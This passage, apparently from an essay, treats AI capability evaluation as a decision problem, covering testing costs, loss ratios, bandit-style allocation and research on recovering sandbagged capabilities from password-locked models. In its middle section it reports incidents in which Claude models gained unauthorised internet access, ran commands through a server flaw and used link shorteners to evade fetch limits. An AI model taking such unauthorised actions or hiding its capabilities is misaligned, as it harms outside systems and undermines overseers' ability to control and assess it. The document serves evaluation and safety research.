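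Delay may be the largest cost of another campaign. Users wait longer for a useful model, and the developer may lose customers to a rival that releases first. Bova and colleagues argue that competition therefore pushes companies to keep evaluations short and predictable. Software companies face a similar choice when they set a release date, and they have formulas for making it.

Running campaigns at the same time can reduce the delay. In the worked example, running three at once cuts the developer's wait to a third and costs 18, compared with an average of 17.1 when the team runs them in turn and stops at the first success. The difference in cost is small because most models in the example lack the capability, so the team would usually have to run all three anyway.

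Testing can also do harm. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models reached the internet because of a misconfiguration in an outside evaluator's test environment. On August 4, AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which AISI had deliberately given it internet access.

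In both sets of incidents, the evaluators ran the models without their usual cyber safeguards to measure what the models could do. This is normal in elicitation, but it makes mistakes more dangerous. Anthropic adds that cyber evaluations reward persistence and creativity in getting round obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times. More elicitation therefore creates more chances for an accident, and an accident is likely to be worst when the model has the capability being tested.

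Checking for such accidents also takes work. Anthropic found the first three cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan missed some transcripts of runs that also had internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), these contained a fourth case, from January. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged. It found no further cases as severe.

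In October Anthropic described less serious actions during evaluations and internal use. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It had also used link shorteners to get past limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some cases involved American government websites. Anthropic judged in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that the cases had minimal real-world impact. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

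A developer can include such harm in the cost of a campaign by adding its probability multiplied by its size. If each campaign has a 1% chance of an incident that costs 100, the cost of a campaign rises from 6 to 7. The best plan is still to run up to three campaigns, but its total cost rises to 26.4. Outsiders bear much of this harm, so it may not appear in a budget that covers only staff and computers.

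Safety measures can delay testing and add work. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It now asks evaluation partners to isolate the test environment, let the model try to break out of it under close supervision, and monitor every run. Removing web access may also lower the detection probability for tasks that depend on it. Partners must also confirm that each challenge is solvable, which should improve both safety and accuracy. An impossible task cannot reveal a capability, and Anthropic says that agents often look for other ways to succeed when the intended route is closed.

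### Which numbers are guesses

The worked example needs a prior, a detection probability, a price and two losses. The table below shows how the best plan changes when one input changes and the losses stay the same.

| Change to the example | Best plan | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | Up to three campaigns | 23.5 |
| Prior of 5% instead of 10% | Up to two | 19.8 |
| Prior of 20% | Up to four | 26.3 |
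| Each campaign costs 12 instead of 6 | Up to two | 39.3 |
| Detection probability of 0.9 instead of 0.6 | Up to two | 12.5 |
| Detection probability of 0.3 | No campaigns; take precautions | 45 |
| Shared blind spot of 5% | Up to three | 28.3 |
| Shared blind spot of 25% | No campaigns; take precautions | 45 |

The cost of staff and computation for a campaign is the easiest input to estimate because the developer has records of earlier campaigns. The loss from delay is less certain because it depends on what competitors do.

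The prior is harder to estimate, but halving or doubling it changes the best plan by only one campaign. Ramsey and colleagues suggest basing it on expert opinion, the record of similar eradication programmes, or simulation. Evaluators can use the record of earlier models, though a new model may be unlike any of them.

The detection probability matters much more. At 0.9, two campaigns are enough and the total cost is about half that of the original example. At 0.3, a developer would need so many campaigns that they would cost more than they save, so it should skip them and take precautions. Positive controls can provide an estimate of this probability, but the estimate is probably too high.

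Ecologists had the same trouble with Regan and colleagues' model. *Using sighting records to declare eradication of an invasive species* notes that the model's two inputs, detectability and persistence, are often difficult to estimate, and uses the pattern of past sightings instead. Evaluators cannot do this for a capability that nobody has yet seen in the model, but they can look at how long similar capabilities went undetected in earlier models. *Robust decisions for declaring eradication of invasive species* criticises both ecological methods for failing to acknowledge uncertainty.

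The size of the shared blind spot is mostly a guess, and a mistake about it is easy to overlook. In this example, testing is not worth its cost if the blind spot is above about 23%. Suppose the true figure is 25%, but a developer assumes there is no blind spot, runs three campaigns that all fail, and releases the model. Its plan costs 47 on average, only slightly more than the 45 for taking precautions at once. But the chance of releasing a model with the capability is 3.0%, almost five times the 0.64% the developer believed. The average cost can hide this difference because it offsets the greater chance of disaster against the savings when the model is harmless.

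The losses are the other major guess. A developer can estimate some of the loss from precautions by counting the staff they need and the legitimate users they block. The loss from a missed capability is much less certain. Ramsey and colleagues say that managers struggle to put a figure on lost biodiversity or damage to their reputation, and that many just try to avoid a false declaration. The figure of 1,000 for a missed capability is even harder to justify, because it has to cover anything from an embarrassing incident to thousands of deaths.

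## How should the stakes of a missed capability change the decision?

An estimate of the loss from a missed capability could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred, so it matters how the best plan changes as the estimate grows. In the worked example, raising the estimate at first makes more testing worthwhile, but raising it further makes testing a waste of money.

### From losses to a standard of evidence

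The decision depends on the loss ratio, L, which is the cost of releasing a model with a missed capability divided by the cost of needless precautions. In the worked example it is 1,000/50, or 20. Kaur derives a standard of evidence from this ratio, using the cost of an unnecessary delay where the example has precautions. Releasing the model is the better choice when

P(capability) × cost of a miss ≤ P(no capability) × cost of needless precautions

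Rearranging this gives a limit on the odds that the model has the capability after testing:

odds after testing ≤ 1/L

By Bayes' rule, a null result therefore justifies release only if

likelihood ratio ≤ 1/(L × prior odds)

With prior odds of 1 to 9 and L = 20, the limit is 0.45. One failed campaign with a detection probability of 0.6 has a likelihood ratio of 0.4, so it just meets the standard.

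Kaur gives the example of a regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay and starts from even odds that the model is unsafe. To justify release, a null result must have a likelihood ratio of 0.01 or less. If the regulator wants to distinguish a model that produces harmful outputs 1% of the time from one that does so 0.5% of the time, 915 independent benchmark prompts with no harmful outputs are enough. Distinguishing a rate of 0.01% from 0.005% takes 92,097 such prompts. Three of Kaur's illustrative adaptive campaigns, each of which finds the capability nine times in ten when it is present, would also meet the standard.

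Kaur wants evaluators to publish the loss ratio and the prior odds with their results. This is a good idea because a reader who thinks the stakes are higher can then recalculate the standard and see whether the null result still meets it.

When campaigns are independent, each failure multiplies the odds by 1 − q. The number of failures needed before release is therefore

n = ln(L × prior odds) / −ln(1 − q), rounded up

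This number stays small because it grows with the logarithm of L. Each tenfold rise in L adds about 2.5 campaigns at a detection probability of 0.6, one at 0.9, and about 6.5 at 0.3. A developer who underestimated the harm by a factor of 100 would need only about five more failed campaigns at 0.6. This holds only if the campaigns are independent. With a shared blind spot of 5%, no number of failures would justify release in the example once L passed 180.

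### Why very high stakes make testing pointless

A developer can use the standard to decide when releasing the model is better than taking precautions, but not whether the testing needed to meet the standard is worth its price. In the table below, only the loss from a missed capability varies. The prior stays at 10%, the detection probability at 0.6, the cost of needless precautions at 50 and the price of a campaign at 6. Taking precautions immediately costs 45 on average in every row.

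| Loss from a missed capability | Loss ratio | Failures needed before release beats precautions | Best plan | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0 | Release without testing | 5 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1 | Up to three campaigns | 23.5 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 4 | Up to six campaigns | 37.5 |
| 30,000 | 600 | 5 | Up to seven campaigns | 43.7 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 6 | Precautions at once | 45 |
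| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 9 | Precautions at once | 45 |

If a missed capability would cause a loss of 10,000, release is a better choice than precautions after four failed campaigns, but the developer should still run two more. The fifth campaign is worth 17 and the sixth is worth 6.8, both more than the cost of 6 per campaign. A seventh would be worth only 2.7.

If missing the capability would cause a loss of 100,000, the best testing plan allows up to eight campaigns and costs about 51. Taking precautions at once costs 45, so the developer should skip the tests and treat the model as capable.

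This happens because the cost of precautions does not depend on the size of the disaster they prevent. Even perfect information would save the developer only the 45 it expects to spend on precautions, whether the disaster would cost 1,000 or a million. But higher stakes call for more campaigns, which raises the cost of testing. A plan of eight campaigns costs 44.2 on average and a plan of nine costs 49.6, so no plan with more than eight is worthwhile at any stakes.

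Testing therefore makes sense only for a middle range of losses, from about 100 to about 38,000 in this example. Below that range the developer should release the model without testing, and above it should take precautions without testing.

An example in dollars shows how wide this range is. Suppose that needless precautions cost $100 million, a campaign costs $12 million and the feared disaster would cost $200 billion, which is within OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A missed capability leads to disaster only if someone uses it and succeeds. If that would happen 1% of the time, the expected loss from a miss is $2 billion. The ratios are then the same as in the original example, and the developer should plan up to three campaigns. At 10% it should plan up to six, and above about 38% it should take precautions without testing. The developer therefore needs to know how likely attackers are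 to use the capability, which it cannot learn from elicitation.

### When precautions might fail

The calculation so far assumes that precautions work perfectly. Suppose instead that they fail 1% of the time, that a missed capability causes a loss of 100,000, and that the developer can also withhold the model, which causes a loss of 500 if the model turns out to be harmless. Taking precautions immediately then has an expected loss of 145, which is the same 45 as before plus 100 from cases where precautions fail. Withholding the model immediately has an expected loss of 450. A better plan is to run up to eight campaigns, withhold the model if one succeeds, and release it if they all fail, which has an expected loss of about 51.

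Testing is worth doing again because the developer could now learn from it that ordinary precautions aren't enough. High stakes make testing pointless only when the developer has a precaution it would be content to rely on if the model had the capability.

### Opus 4 and the ASL-3 protections

Anthropic made roughly this choice in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These are stronger defences against theft of the model and against its use in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 needed them. It said that it could not clearly rule out the danger for Opus 4, although it had done so for every earlier model, and that a firm conclusion would take more study.

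Under Anthropic's policy at the time, that doubt was enough to require the stronger protections. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had begun preparing for this while its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, still did not require them. Such preparation changes the decision because much of the work of taking precautions is building them, and a developer that has already built them can apply them to an uncertain case with less effort.

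Anthropic still had to test Opus 4 for more dangerous abilities, and it ruled out the need for the next level of protection, ASL-4. Because the company had treated the model as capable at one level, testing moved to the level above, where it was not prepared to rely on its existing protections.

### A threshold met by forecast

In November 2026 Anthropic went further and conceded a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, because of models it expected to build. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model meets this threshold if it can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, and the automation of research is a plausible cause of much of the increase. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies the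 effective scale of AI development by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 81.

On November 10, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares that statement with the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier. In the system card, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold but called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card covered one model and the filing covered the company's expected rate of progress.

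No prompt or scaffold could have settled this question, because the threshold concerns the pace of a whole company's research. But the case for acting before there is proof is the same, and may be stronger. By the time benchmark scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind it is finished, so a company that waits for proof will take its precautions late. Anthropic acknowledged on November 2 that it had failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred.

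The evidence was also very close to the threshold. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. It would make little sense for major precautions to depend on the difference between 1.97 and 2.

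### The case against conceding a threshold

One objection to treating models as capable without proof is that harmless models are placed under precautions too, which burdens users and researchers. Anthropic acknowledged that its ASL-3 classifiers, programs that monitor conversations and block dangerous ones, would sometimes affect legitimate queries and need extra computation. The ASL-3 security measures include more than 100 controls, such as requiring two people to authorise access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model).

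Developers can reduce this cost by keeping precautions narrow. Anthropic aimed its measures at long series of steps towards a weapon and did not try to block single, commonly available facts such as the formula for sarin. Its current policy also allows trusted users to be exempted from the classifiers. But if the cost is still high, the objection can change the answer. In the worked example with a loss of 100,000, doubling the cost of needless precautions from 50 to 100 raises the expected cost of taking them at once from 45 to 90, which makes the plan of up to eight campaigns much better, at 51.

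The other objection is that a threshold loses its meaning if companies declare it crossed without evidence. If they routinely do this as a precaution, the public can't tell a dangerous model from one whose capabilities are uncertain, and may stop paying attention to the announcements.

The November statement is open to this objection. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Outsiders cannot easily find out. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Zinner adds that the redacted evidence included forecasts for future models, which a determination based on expectations relies on.

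Anthropic also said in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold. Its policy lists what it plans to do at this point, including keeping logs of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not promise to adopt those on its own. Treating a model as capable adds little safety if the company then does less than it thinks the capability calls for.

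The objection is weaker against the decision about Opus 4. Anthropic named the model, applied specific protections and said that it might remove or adjust them if further study showed that the model was below the threshold. It also ruled out the need for ASL-3 protections on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, so the threshold still distinguished between the two models. A developer can keep a threshold meaningful by stating whether it has shown that a model has the capability or is only assuming so, and what evidence would change its mind.

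A developer can also mislead the public by insisting that a model is below a threshold when the argument for it is weak. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and concluded that it did not adequately support its claim of very low catastrophic risk from automated research. A developer that can't tell whether a model is below the threshold would inform the public better by saying so and explaining that it is taking precautions than by making a confident claim with poor support.

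Developers should keep testing after they concede a threshold. Once the precautions are in place, further testing no longer delays the release, and a convincing null result would let the developer drop unnecessary precautions. Developers may not drop them often. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic planned to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. That could mean provisional precautions tend to become permanent, but it could equally mean later models needed them.

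### Losses without a limit

Anthropic's policy covers existential threats, and some people would not assign a finite value to the loss from human extinction. Without a finite value, expected-loss reasoning fails, and how it fails depends on the developer's options.

If a missed capability could cause an unlimited loss, a developer with precautions that are certain to work at a finite cost should take them at once for every model. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of that loss outweighs any finite cost, so no test result short of certainty could change the decision, and no test is worth running.

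If the loss from a missed capability is unlimited, there are no precautions, and the developer can only choose when to stop testing and release, it should never stop. Each campaign removes part of the unlimited loss, so it is worth more than it costs. If the loss is finite, even if very large, the developer should eventually stop. With a loss of a billion, a million times the original figure, the developer in the example would stop after 18 failed campaigns.

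In the more realistic case where precautions might fail, expected-loss reasoning can't rank the options. If releasing the model, taking precautions and withholding it each leave some chance of extinction, however small, all three have an unlimited expected loss. Yet almost anyone would prefer a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction to a one-in-ten chance.

A cap solves the mathematical problem by treating all losses above some level as equal. In the testing range, the exact level matters little, because a cap ten times as high adds only two or three campaigns. It matters much more near the top of that range, where raising the cap from 30,000 to 40,000 in the example reduces the recommended testing from up to seven campaigns to none. A cap also treats a disaster that kills millions the same as one that kills everyone if both exceed it, so a developer should not use it to choose between precautions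 against the two.

Setting a risk tolerance avoids having to put a monetary value on the disaster. The developer, or preferably a regulator, decides in advance how large a chance of a missed capability it will accept. If there is initially a 10% chance that the model has the capability, and each campaign has a 0.6 probability of detecting it if present, a tolerance of 1% requires three campaigns that find nothing, 0.1% requires six and 0.01% requires eight. But a tolerance still implies a view about losses. Someone who releases a model at exactly 1% is acting as if a miss were 99 times as bad as needless precautions, and should check that they agree with that ratio. The rule also has to specify what happens if testing can't reach the tolerance at a reasonable cost, or the team may keep testing indefinitely or relax the tolerance without saying so.

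At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies committed to defining thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, note that estimates for rare or new kinds of catastrophe may give a very broad plausible range instead of a clear line, and that capability thresholds can contain unstated risk tolerances. They recommend aiming for "good, not perfect" thresholds, erring on the side of safety, and leaving margins for errors in estimating and reducing the risk.

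One kind of margin puts the warning line below the dangerous level, as Anthropic's yellow lines did. In Bova and colleagues' model, with a test sensitivity of 0.5, putting the line three units lower raises the chance of catching an AI model that has only just become dangerous from zero to 78%. But AI models between the two lines then get precautions they don't need, so a wide margin makes sense when precautions are much less burdensome than better tests.

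A developer can also add a margin by requiring stronger evidence than the calculation calls for, in case the inputs are wrong. Suppose it tolerates a 1% chance of a missed capability and believes that each campaign's detection probability is 0.6. After three failed campaigns, it would calculate a 0.7% chance that the model has the capability, but if the true detection probability is 0.3, that chance is 3.7%. If the developer aimed for 0.1% instead, it would run six campaigns, and if they all failed the true chance would be 1.3%. That is still above 1%, so even a tenfold margin would not quite make up for overestimating the detection probability by a factor of two.

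## How should effort be divided among prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning?

A developer needs fewer campaigns when each one is more likely to find a capability that is present, and that likelihood depends on the methods used. A team has to divide a limited budget among prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning before it knows how well any of them will work on the model.

Mathematicians call this a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler with a fixed number of plays faces several machines, each with its own unknown pattern of payouts. The gambler has to use some plays to find out which machine is best, which leaves fewer for playing that machine. For evaluators, the machines are methods, the plays are attempts and the payouts are scores.

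### The best result instead of the average

In the standard bandit problem, the gambler wants the largest total payout and looks for the machine with the highest average. Evaluators need only one very good result. Suppose that rewording the prompt scores 40% every time, while fine-tuning scores 20% nine times in ten and 80% one time in ten. Fine-tuning averages only 26%, so a standard bandit algorithm would settle on rewording the prompt. Yet 20 attempts at fine-tuning have an 88% chance of producing at least one score of 80%.

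*The Max K-Armed Bandit* (Cicirello and Smith, 2005) posed this version of the problem, in which only the best single payout counts. The best method then depends on the budget. With one attempt, the team should reword the prompt. With four, it does best by mixing methods. One attempt at rewording the prompt and three at fine-tuning have an average best score of 50.8%, compared with 40.6% for four attempts at fine-tuning. A gambler who wanted the largest total and knew every machine's average could play the machine with the highest average every time.

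### Rules for dividing attempts

Cicirello and Smith showed that, under certain assumptions, the method with the best results so far should get a share of attempts that grows extremely fast (double exponentially) compared with the others. Streeter and Smith (2006), in *A Simple Distribution-Free Approach to the Max k-Armed Bandit Problem*, proposed a more patient rule called Threshold Ascent:

1. Start with a threshold of zero.
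2. For each method, count the results above the threshold.
3. Once the methods together have produced a set number of results above the threshold, such as 100, raise it until fewer than that number remain above it.
4. Next, try the method that might plausibly have the highest chance of beating the threshold, giving the benefit of the doubt to methods with few attempts. Then return to step 2.

As the threshold rises, the rule compares methods only by how often each produces excellent results. Streeter and Smith tested it on 169 hard scheduling problems, with five search methods and 10,000 attempts per problem. For each rule, they added up how much longer its best schedules were than the shortest found by any of the five methods. The total was 188 for Threshold Ascent, 345 for taking turns among the methods and 355 for the best single method. A version of Cicirello and Smith's rule came to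 609, because it usually settled on one method after at most 10 to 20 attempts with each. Many elicitation campaigns have no more attempts than that, so a team that commits to whichever method leads early could easily make the same mistake.

Taking turns did well because different methods were best on different problems. With K methods, it also needs at most K times as many attempts as using only the best method from the start. *No Regret Bound for Extreme Bandits* (Nishihara, Lopez-Paz and Bottou, 2015) proved that no rule can guarantee better than this in every case.

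In *Put CASH on Bandits*, Rezaei Balef, Vernade and Eggensperger (2025) reply that the proof relies on extreme cases. They studied the related task of choosing and tuning machine-learning methods, where scores had a ceiling and most results lay close to it. In that setting, a few attempts reveal a lot about how well a method can do, and their rule, MaxUCB, outperformed earlier ones on four benchmarks. Elicitation may be less predictable, as Project Naptime's sudden jump showed.

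Sometimes the attempts give no guidance on which method to pursue. In an example from Streeter and Smith, two methods nearly always score ½, but one reaches 1 once per thousand attempts and the other five times per thousand. The scores don't distinguish the methods until a 1 appears, and then the search is over. The same problem arises when a model keeps failing a pass-or-fail test. The team must then either rely on what it knew about the methods beforehand or find a finer measure, such as how many steps of an attack the model completes.

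### Successive halving

When a team can improve each configuration gradually, it can start many and drop the weakest as it goes. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Jamieson and Talwalkar, 2015) studies one such rule, called successive halving. The team divides its budget equally among the rounds, splits each round's budget equally among the remaining configurations, and discards the worse half at the end of each round.

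Suppose a team has eight configurations and 240 hours. Halving eight down to one takes three rounds, so each round gets 80 hours. All eight get 10 hours each in the first round, the best four get another 20 each, and the best two get another 40 each. The winner gets 70 hours in total, compared with 30 if the team had divided the time equally. In Jamieson and Talwalkar's experiments on tuning, this kind of allocation typically reached similar accuracy about ten times as fast as the usual approaches.

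The team risks discarding a configuration that improves slowly at first. Jamieson and Talwalkar point out that without knowing how fast a configuration improves, nobody can rule out that it will end up best. Fine-tuning starts slowly because a team may spend a week collecting training examples before it has any score to report, so it will lose if the team compares it with prompts in the first round. The team can avoid this by halving only among configurations of the same kind, such as eight scaffolds or eight sets of training data.

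### Pandora's box

None of these rules accounts for differences in cost between methods. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) solves a version of the problem that includes them. A searcher named Pandora faces several closed boxes. Each costs a known amount to open and contains a prize of uncertain size, though she knows the odds. She can open as many boxes as she likes but keeps only the best prize she finds.

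Pandora gives each box a reservation value, z, which is the prize that would make her indifferent between keeping it and opening the box. At that value, the expected gain above z equals the cost of opening the box:

E[max(X − z, 0)] = c

Here X is the prize and c is the cost. She opens the box with the highest z first, and stops when the best prize so far exceeds the z of every closed box. Weitzman proved that no other strategy does better on average if the prizes are independent.

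Suppose a team can try three methods once each, and would pay one unit for each extra percentage point on its best score.

| Method | Cost | Possible scores | Average score | Reservation value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt | 2 | 30 or 40, equally likely | 35 | 36 |
| New scaffold | 5 | 25 or 55, equally likely | 40 | 45 |
| Fine-tuning | 9 | 90 with a 30% chance, otherwise 10 | 34 | 60 |

Fine-tuning has a reservation value of 60, because 0.3 × (90 − 60) = 9. The team should try it first, even though it has the highest cost and the lowest average score and usually fails. If it scores 90, the team stops. If it scores 10, the team tries the scaffold, and then the prompt if the scaffold scores only 25.

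A team that starts with the cheapest method always runs all three, at a total cost of 16, because even a score of 55 is low enough to make fine-tuning worth trying. The recommended order costs 13.2 on average because it often ends early. Both orders have the same average best score of 58.5.

A method's place in the order depends on its chance of producing a result good enough to make the other methods unnecessary. The low end of its range has no effect. If fine-tuning scored 0 instead of 10 when it failed, its reservation value would still be 60.

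This reasoning assumes that the team can try the other methods afterwards. If it has time for only one, it should choose the scaffold, which has the highest average score after costs. Weitzman warns that the rule does not work when Pandora can open only a limited number of boxes, so a team with a tight deadline should be more cautious about starting with a gamble.

The advice also changes if the team only wants to know whether the model can do the task at all. Every success is then worth the same amount, R, so a wide range of possible scores gives fine-tuning no advantage. The reservation value becomes R − c/p, where c is the method's cost and p is its chance of success, so the team should start with the method that has the highest chance of success per unit of cost. A prompt that costs 2 and has a 10% chance of success (5% per unit) comes before fine-tuning that costs 9 and has a 36% chance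 (4% per unit).

The model may also lack the capability, in which case every method fails. Because of this possibility, each failure lowers the remaining methods' chances of success by the same proportion, provided the methods have no other shared cause of failure. This affects when the team should stop, as in the earlier calculation of the value of information, but not the order in which it should try the methods.

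### Stopping when an answer is good enough

Researchers have recently applied Pandora's problem to language models. A common way to get a better answer is to sample a fixed number of answers, such as 32, score them with a reward model (a second model that rates answers) and keep the best. This wastes computation if a good answer comes early. Each new answer is like another identical box, so Weitzman's rule is to keep sampling until an answer's score exceeds the reservation value. The rule is hard to apply because nobody knows in advance how likely each score is.

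*BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates the odds during sampling. It draws three answers, estimates the average and spread of their scores, and continues only while the expected improvement justifies generating another answer. The table shows results on mathematics problems with one of the paper's two reward models.

| Model | Accuracy with 32 answers | Accuracy with BEACON | Average answers with BEACON |
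|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.4% | 32.8% | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.2% | 54.0% | 6.5 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 95.5% | 94.8% | 5.0 |

BEACON sampled 51–84% fewer answers and lost at most about one percentage point of accuracy. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) describes a method that stops sampling when an answer beats a deliberately high estimate of the reservation value. This method matched the quality of sampling a fixed number of answers while using 15–35% fewer.

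Evaluators could save computation this way when they repeat a fixed setup and the scores vary smoothly. Using BEACON to look for a rare success would be dangerous, because it assumes that scores follow a normal distribution and, like optstop's width rule, stops sooner when the scores agree. If the first three attempts all score zero, the main version of its rule stops immediately.

Better statistics cannot fully solve this problem. Kalayci and colleagues note that if the scores can follow any distribution, no stopping rule can keep its shortfall within a fixed limit. Suppose each attempt costs $1 and every result so far has been worth $10. If one attempt in 10,000 produces a result worth $1 million, the team should continue, because each attempt is worth about $100 on average. If no such result exists, it should stop. A few hundred attempts will probably produce only ordinary results in either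 case, so they do little to show the team which case it is in. Any rule that works well must assume something about how likely the rare successes are, and for a dangerous capability that is often what the evaluators want to find out.

### Methods that share failures

Weitzman's proof requires the boxes to be independent, but elicitation methods can share a blind spot.

Suppose a model has a capability, but there is a 30% chance that it hides it from prompting and scaffolding. If the model isn't hiding the capability, prompting finds it 50% of the time and scaffolding 60% of the time. Fine-tuning finds it 80% of the time whether or not the model is hiding it. The three methods take 2, 5 and 10 units of effort. A team that treats them as independent would try prompting, then scaffolding, then fine-tuning, in order of their chance of success per unit of effort. But if prompting fails, the chance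 that the model is hiding the capability rises from 30% to 46%, and scaffolding's chance of success falls from 42% to 32%. Fine-tuning then has a better chance of success per unit of effort than scaffolding, so the team should try it second.

A team should therefore revise its order after each failure, and often switch to a different kind of method. Finding the best order is hard in general. *Approximating Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2021) notes that Weitzman's simple rule is no longer optimal when the boxes are related, and that the best rule may depend on everything seen so far. But *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) showed that reservation values still work outside Weitzman's original setting, for many kinds of learning during the search.

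### Methods that combine or come in stages

In the Pandora's box model, the searcher keeps only one prize, but evaluators can combine fine-tuning with a better scaffold and get a higher score than either gives alone. *The Elicitation Game* found signs that combining techniques improves elicitation. A team can treat each combination as another box, which it can open only after developing the techniques being combined.

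*Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) reviews the case where some boxes must be opened before others. If each box has at most one prerequisite, a modified reservation value still gives the best order. With more complicated prerequisites, finding a plan that achieves even a fixed fraction of the best possible value can be computationally intractable.

They also describe a version in which the searcher pays for an option in stages and learns more at each one. After each stage, the searcher recalculates that option's reservation value and continues with whichever option now has the highest. This suits fine-tuning well, because a team can write a few training examples, do a small run and then decide whether to collect more, instead of committing the full cost of 9 at the start.

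### Methods that improve with practice

A team's tenth attempt at fine-tuning is usually better than its first, because by then the team has fixed its data and learned which settings work. This is similar to a rising bandit, a bandit problem in which a machine pays more the more the gambler plays it.

Rezaei Balef and colleagues describe an algorithm for this case. It assumes that each method's best score rises by smaller and smaller amounts, which makes it possible to eliminate a method safely. For example, if the last attempt at fine-tuning added 2 points and there is time for ten more attempts, fine-tuning can gain at most 20 points. A team whose scaffold is already more than 20 points ahead can drop fine-tuning.

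The assumption is reasonable for small refinements but not for a method that has yet to work. A fine-tuning pipeline with a bug may score zero for six attempts and then jump 40 points when someone fixes the bug. Later versions of the algorithm relax the assumption, for example by requiring only that the moving average of the scores rise by shrinking amounts, but a long run of zeros followed by a jump violates that too. The team should fix known faults before judging a method by its score curve.

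### Which methods recover a hidden capability

All these rules depend on an estimate of how likely each method is to work. The best evidence comes from positive controls in which researchers have deliberately hidden a capability.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) used models that imitated a much weaker model unless given a password. They tried to recover the hidden performance without the password, mainly with models of about 7 billion parameters.

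Fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains little information. Training on one type of problem usually unlocked the others too, even when the researchers had locked them with different passwords. Training on a subject that had not been locked was much less effective.

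The quality of the examples mattered more than the quantity. Training on examples from a weaker model raised performance above that model's level but often left it well below the hidden level, however many examples the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues think this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, because the company fine-tuned the model on examples from an earlier Claude. Weak examples will be a bigger problem when models can do things that no human expert can demonstrate.

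If evaluators have no good examples but can recognise a good answer, they can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for its successes. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden ability in code, but did worse in mathematics when the model was imitating one that hardly ever solved a problem, because there were few successes to reward.

*The Elicitation Game* used circuit-breaking, a kind of training that disrupts the model's internal activity when the password is missing, to make the capability harder to recover. Prompting still recovered the capability on multiple-choice questions, from both these models and ordinary password-locked ones. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning recovered it from the circuit-broken model. Steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activity, failed even on multiple-choice questions.

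Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, found that the problem was partly in how earlier researchers had steered. Their method sets the activity along a chosen direction to the level it has when the model answers honestly. In locked models, accuracy stayed low until the activity passed a threshold, so a small push in the right direction did nothing. On 11 password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the method recovered 94–101% of the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning. On three locked models released with *The Elicitation Game*, it recovered 99%, 94% and 44%. It did not restore coherent answers in a circuit-broken model.

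In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the components that pass information between words. They compared how the heads worked together when four models answered honestly and when they were told to underperform. They then switched off the heads whose connections to their usual group had weakened the most. This recovered more of the suppressed performance than switching off random heads, and it lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points. Using the same information also improved existing prompting and fine-tuning methods.

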